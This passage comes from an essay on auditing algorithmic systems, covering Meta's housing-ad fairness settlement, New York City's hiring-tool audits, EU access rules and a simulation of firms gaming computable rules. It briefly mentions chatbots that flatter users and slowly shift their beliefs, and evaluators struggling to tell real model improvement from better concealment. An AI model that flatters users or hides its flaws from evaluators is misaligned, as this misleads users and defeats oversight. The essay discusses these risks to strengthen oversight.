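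The system compares two shares for each group *g*. The eligible ratio, *E*_g, starts from everyone the advertiser's criteria would allow to see the advert. It is the group's share of all the impressions (single showings of any advert) that those people received in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio, *D*_g, is the group's share of the impressions of this particular advert. The settlement's "variance" is

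½ Σ_g |*E*_g − *D*_g|.

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but 60 percent of an advert's impressions go to women, the variance is 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the baseline. Meta knows the sex that users report and estimates their race from their surname and postcode.

When an advert drifts too far from the baseline, the system raises or lowers the bid that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the targets required the variance to be no more than 10 percent in 91.7 percent of adverts by sex and in 81.0 percent by estimated race.

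This approach can be used on opaque systems, because nobody has to explain why the software shows an advert to one viewer rather than another. It also leaves the proxy unchanged, so the auction still ranks adverts by predicted clicks while a second program works to counteract the result.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that an independent reviewer had verified the company's compliance. The reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, recalculated the results from aggregated data supplied by Meta and found a zero percent difference from Meta's own figures. This shows that Meta did its arithmetic correctly. But as Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse could not look inside Meta's systems, ran no test adverts and received no information about costs. Meta had proposed the firm, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid it.

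### Whether more people saw the adverts

Imana and colleagues ran a test that the settlement had not required. They ran each advert twice, once with a label declaring it a housing advert, which switches the correction on, and once without. Meta may reject a real housing advert that lacks the label, so the researchers used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. At $20 an advert, the 36 pairs cost at most $1,440.

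The correction met the settlement's requirement. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it. Variance by sex needed less correction, since 15 of 18 adverts were already below 5 percent.

However, the corrected adverts reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02 percent more. For the hair product, which the researchers expected the software to show mainly to Black women, both groups saw the advert less in four of six pairs. Lawyers and philosophers call this levelling down, because the gap closes without anyone gaining. When the researchers instead split an advert's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

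The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the corrected adverts. This assumes that the system works, and may make the corrected adverts look closer to the target than they were. The fall in reach is a firmer finding because it does not depend on the baseline, although the two copies of each advert ran on separate audiences and may have faced different competition.

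The settlement's measure is itself a proxy, and Imana and colleagues show how a company could score well on it without giving more people access to housing adverts. The measure counts impressions rather than people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a perfect result by sex. It also counts every advert equally, regardless of size. The researchers used political adverts as a stand-in for housing adverts because Meta publishes their budgets and reach. In a sample of 32,867, the largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of the impressions. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could have left almost four fifths of impressions uncorrected and still met its target for race. The researchers do not claim that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's calculation would not have revealed it.

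Meta also voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit. With no label, 60 to 65 percent of the hair advert's viewers were Black. The housing label reduced this share to 43 or 44 percent, but the job and credit labels reduced it only to between 55 and 60 percent, which left the variance above the 10 percent limit for housing. The evidence is limited to one advert repeated three times, but it suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where no court was checking.

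### When the supervision ended

The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. On 9 July, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Meta still required American advertisers to label adverts for housing, jobs and financial services, and restricted how they could target them. Because those terms govern what advertisers may choose, they don't show whether Meta still corrects the delivery, or how closely. Once the reviewer's reports stop, an outsider would have to buy adverts again to find out.

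Buying adverts to test a platform has also worked elsewhere. Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* reports a finding by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Meta's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex. Global Witness, a campaign group, provided the evidence by paying Facebook to show real vacancies from the jobs website Indeed with neutral wording and pictures.

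A later American settlement gives its auditor more access. On 26 August 2026 a judge approved a consent decree between Meta and 29 states over harm to children, as Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) reports. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Meta and a committee of states will jointly choose the auditor, who will publish summaries. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) adds that the auditor will have broad access to company information and can communicate directly with the attorneys general. With that access, the auditor could ask what the feed rewards, which Guidehouse had no way to do. But the decree took years of litigation and covers only one company.

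### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The audit is required whether or not anyone suspects the tool is biased. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

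The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.6. For tools that only give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark, and an employer doesn't have to stop using a tool with a low ratio. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether a high score predicts good job performance.

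The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly. For example, a tool is covered if its score outweighs every other criterion, but not if a recruiter treats the score as one consideration among several. The employer decides whether its tool qualifies.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use a tool the law covers, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. They called this "null compliance". An employer with an embarrassing audit has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

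In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The department responsible had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff called the city's information line about such tools, most of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

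A law meant to work without complaints had therefore come to depend on rejected applicants to notice that an audit was missing from a website, know that the law required one, and report it. The gap between one case and 17 also suggests that much of the problem was that the department didn't look hard enough, which a city can fix more easily than it can make a neural network transparent.

A missing audit can at least help people who sue for other reasons, because they can show that a company has no test results without explaining how its software works. Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List* (2026) reports that 26 current and former employees accused Meta in July 2026 of using AI to choose whom to lay off. They say the software relied on measures such as keystrokes and computer activity, which nobody on medical or parental leave can accumulate, and that Meta had not tested it for bias as California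 and New York City require. Meta says people made the decisions. New York City's law mentions hiring and promotion, so it may not cover layoffs.

### Looking from the inside

European law gives some outsiders access to internal data. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let researchers apply for data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and are studying a systemic risk, such as an effect on public health or elections. The data can include what a feed recommended and the results of tests on new features. A platform can object that a request endangers its security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

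With such data, a researcher could run a study like the hospital one on a video feed, checking whether people who receive the highest-scoring videos are better or worse off. But the researcher has to find the money and know which data to request. The act also doesn't cover hospitals, lenders or employers, however many people their systems score.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. The Commission can also test the models itself or through experts it appoints, and ask for source code if it needs to. It does not have to wait for a complaint or take the developer's word. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But it tests models mainly to check compliance and study Europe-wide risks, so a hiring tool that an employer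 builds on one of them could go wrong without the Commission ever getting involved. Illinois has opted for annual audits of AI developers, starting in 2028.

Employees can see more than any outsider. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Since January 2026, California has protected certain staff at developers of the most advanced models, chiefly when they report a danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Most specification gaming does far less harm than that. Frances Haugen could reveal what Facebook's ranking system did only because the company's own researchers had studied it. If a company has never tested its system, its employees may have nothing to reveal.

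In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might get the access that METR said it lacked when it tried to tell real improvement from better concealment. They would also be present while the developer is still choosing its training rewards. But both pledges are voluntary, so their value depends largely on whether the evaluators may publish findings the company would rather keep quiet, and on who can dismiss them.

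### Errors as a reason to open the files

Companies often answer requests for information by saying that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat the system. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that releasing the code would not be enough anyway. He wants developers to disclose how they tested a system before releasing it, because this indicates how prone the system is to specification gaming. He also wants them to keep evaluating it after release.

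In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a way to decide when to override secrecy. They regard those who build and use decision systems as agents of the public, much as managers are agents of shareholders. Agents may serve their own interests, and secrecy helps them do it, so courts and regulators should not take claims about trade secrets or cheating at face value.

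Under their proposal, the decision-maker first discloses how often the system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups. Competitors and cheats learn almost nothing from this. If the errors fall heavily on one group, or mostly take one form, the law presumes that the decision-maker must disclose more. Unless the decision-maker can rebut the presumption by explaining the pattern, it has to reveal more in stages, perhaps to a regulator before the public, even if its claim to secrecy has some merit. These disclosures might cover the training data and the main design choices, which a developer can describe even when nobody understands the finished model.

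Michigan's unemployment system illustrates how this might work. Most of its fraud findings were wrong. The state gained money from false accusations and lost it on missed frauds, so errors that favored the state this heavily would be a good reason to ask what the system had been designed to do. Publishing the error rate would not have helped anyone commit fraud.

Cofone and Strandburg treat skewed errors as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of discrimination. This avoids the long dispute over which statistical definition of fairness the law should adopt, and gives a company the chance to justify the errors. Their proposal would also help where nobody has complained, because the company would have to publish its errors anyway.

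A trigger based on error rates is hard to apply because errors have to be measured against a right answer. The hospital's algorithm would have set off the trigger if the hospital had counted errors in predicting patients' health, but not if it had counted errors in predicting their costs. An employer has no right answer for the people it rejected. Whoever defines an error therefore has much of the power over when the trigger is set off, and that should not be the company that chose the proxy.

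### A duty to know

Some harms appear only in data that the developer holds. A person who talks to a flattering chatbot for months reads one exchange at a time and may not notice a gradual change in her beliefs. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer owes her a duty to look for that change.

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act in the interests of another person, who relies on the fiduciary's judgement. Lange contends that developers of assistants built for advice, companionship or long-term use are in this position, because they control how the assistant behaves, the user cannot check it, and the assistant's manner invites her trust. Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which includes finding out what they need to know to judge competently. A developer that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look has failed in this duty, even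 if there was no harm or nobody could have prevented it.

Under this argument, the kind of proxy also matters. Training an assistant on satisfaction ratings is at first a question of competence, because ratings are an imperfect measure of the user's interests. It becomes disloyalty if the developer knows that the ratings mislead and leaves them in place because correcting them would reduce engagement. Training an assistant to keep people coming back is a conflict of interest from the start.

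Lange accepts that the duty has to be reasonable and that developers will say monitoring costs too much. People with no commercial tie to the developer should therefore review such claims. They should have access to its monitoring systems and cost estimates, and the right to publish their findings. Developers should monitor for slow drift as well as sudden failures, and decide in advance what they will do when they find something.

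The proposal concerns how companies should organise themselves, not what a user could claim in court, but adopting it as law could reverse the incentive to stay ignorant. For the developer in the earlier example, with a 2 percent chance of exposure, testing and repair cost $1.6 million more on average than staying ignorant. If a regulator had an even chance of asking for the test results, a fine of more than $3.2 million for having none would make testing cheaper, whereas a penalty for the flaw alone had to exceed $500 million. It is much easier to check whether a company has run a test than whether its system has a hidden fault.

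The duty has two drawbacks. The developer has to watch users more closely to see what they cannot, and Lange concedes that this gives it more power over them. The duty is also owed only to users, so it does not protect the friend who never gets an apology, or an applicant whom an employer's software has marked down.

### Certifying the wrong goal

Nearly all of these rules face the objection that, if the audit begins after an organisation has chosen the system's objective, the auditor may certify that the system pursues the wrong goal very well. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) makes this point with the hospital algorithm and warns of "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes an audit and is then presented to the public with the auditor's authority behind it.

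New York's measure, the impact ratio, might have led an auditor to conclude that the hospital's algorithm favoured Black patients. On the study's figures, the algorithm automatically selected about 4.5 percent of Black patients and 2.8 percent of White patients each year, which gives impact ratios of 1 for Black patients and about 0.63 for White patients. It selected more Black patients because they were sicker, but not nearly as many as their illness justified.

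Ragnedda and Ruiu reply that auditors should examine the objective too. They would have every important audit answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and why does each proxy represent the real goal?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who gains from the system, and who bears its errors and the work of correcting them?
- Who can contest a decision and get it changed?

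They think existing impact assessments and procurement reviews could include these questions without a new agency. If the hospital had been required to explain in writing why cost represented need, someone would at least have had to defend the assumption. A company could still give a plausible answer such as "Sicker patients cost more", which is true on average, and an entire industry accepted it. The answer would have been more useful if the auditor had also checked it against a different measure, such as patients' test results, as the researchers eventually did.

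Auditing outputs is still useful when people already agree on what the outputs should look like. For example, people didn't need to agree on the purpose of Facebook's ad auction before objecting that housing adverts were reaching different races unequally.

### Gaming the audit

The other objection is that companies will treat the audit as one more score to raise. When a rule states exactly what it measures, companies also learn what they can neglect. Volkswagen deliberately gamed its emissions test, and the advert settlement allowed a company to game its audit without breaking any rule.

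He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, explored this with a simulation of rules written in a form that computers can read and apply. Each simulated market had 80 firms and ran for 240 periods, and the main comparison repeated this 30 times for each type of rule. In every period, a firm chose one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. It learned by trial and error which paid best, using the same simple method as the pricing programs described earlier. The simulation counted a firm as close to the limit when

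0 ≤ *θ* − *r* ≤ 0.045,

where *r* is the riskiness of its conduct and *θ* the most that the law allows.

| Type of rule | Share of firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, never updated | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Computable, never updated | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Computable, updated when harm or crowding near the limit rises | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Computable, updated, with random audit margins and a check on outcomes | 38.0% | 0.177 |

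Making the rules computable raised consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202, about 15 percent, because more firms found profitable conduct near the limit. Open violations also became more common. Updating the rules helped a little. The last design brought harm almost back to its original level without increasing the expected number of audits.

These figures describe an invented market, and the harm has no real-world unit. The simulation assigns each strategy its cost and its harm, and assumes that computable rules also let firms adjust faster and copy one another more. Much of the result follows from those assumptions. He largely acknowledges this, presenting the result as a possible mechanism rather than an estimate of how real firms behave. The simulation leaves out the burden that vague rules place on honest firms, and its result isn't an argument for writing laws vaguely.

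In a smaller set of runs comparing remedies, removing the random margins raised harm only from 0.177 to 0.179, while removing the check on outcomes raised it to 0.197. With more frequent audits but neither safeguard, harm was 0.196. On these assumptions, a regulator does better by stepping in when people are getting hurt, even if the firm has met the written rule, than by checking compliance with that rule more often.

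Some loopholes are also easy to close once someone has pointed them out. Imana and colleagues recommend that a settlement like Meta's count the people reached instead of impressions, set separate targets for large and small adverts, and have the reviewer check which adverts miss the limit. If the auditor also bought test adverts without warning, the company would find it harder to manipulate its figures, because it would not know which of its millions of adverts were the auditor's.

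In the simulation, the check on outcomes works best when the harm is easy to observe, and the regulator receives a signal of the harm, even if it is late and imprecise. A regulator of hiring tools or care programmes receives no signal until somebody collects the data, for instance by comparing the health of patients with equal scores or sending in matched applications that differ in one detail. This makes the check's reliance on observable harm a more serious weakness here than in most areas of regulation.
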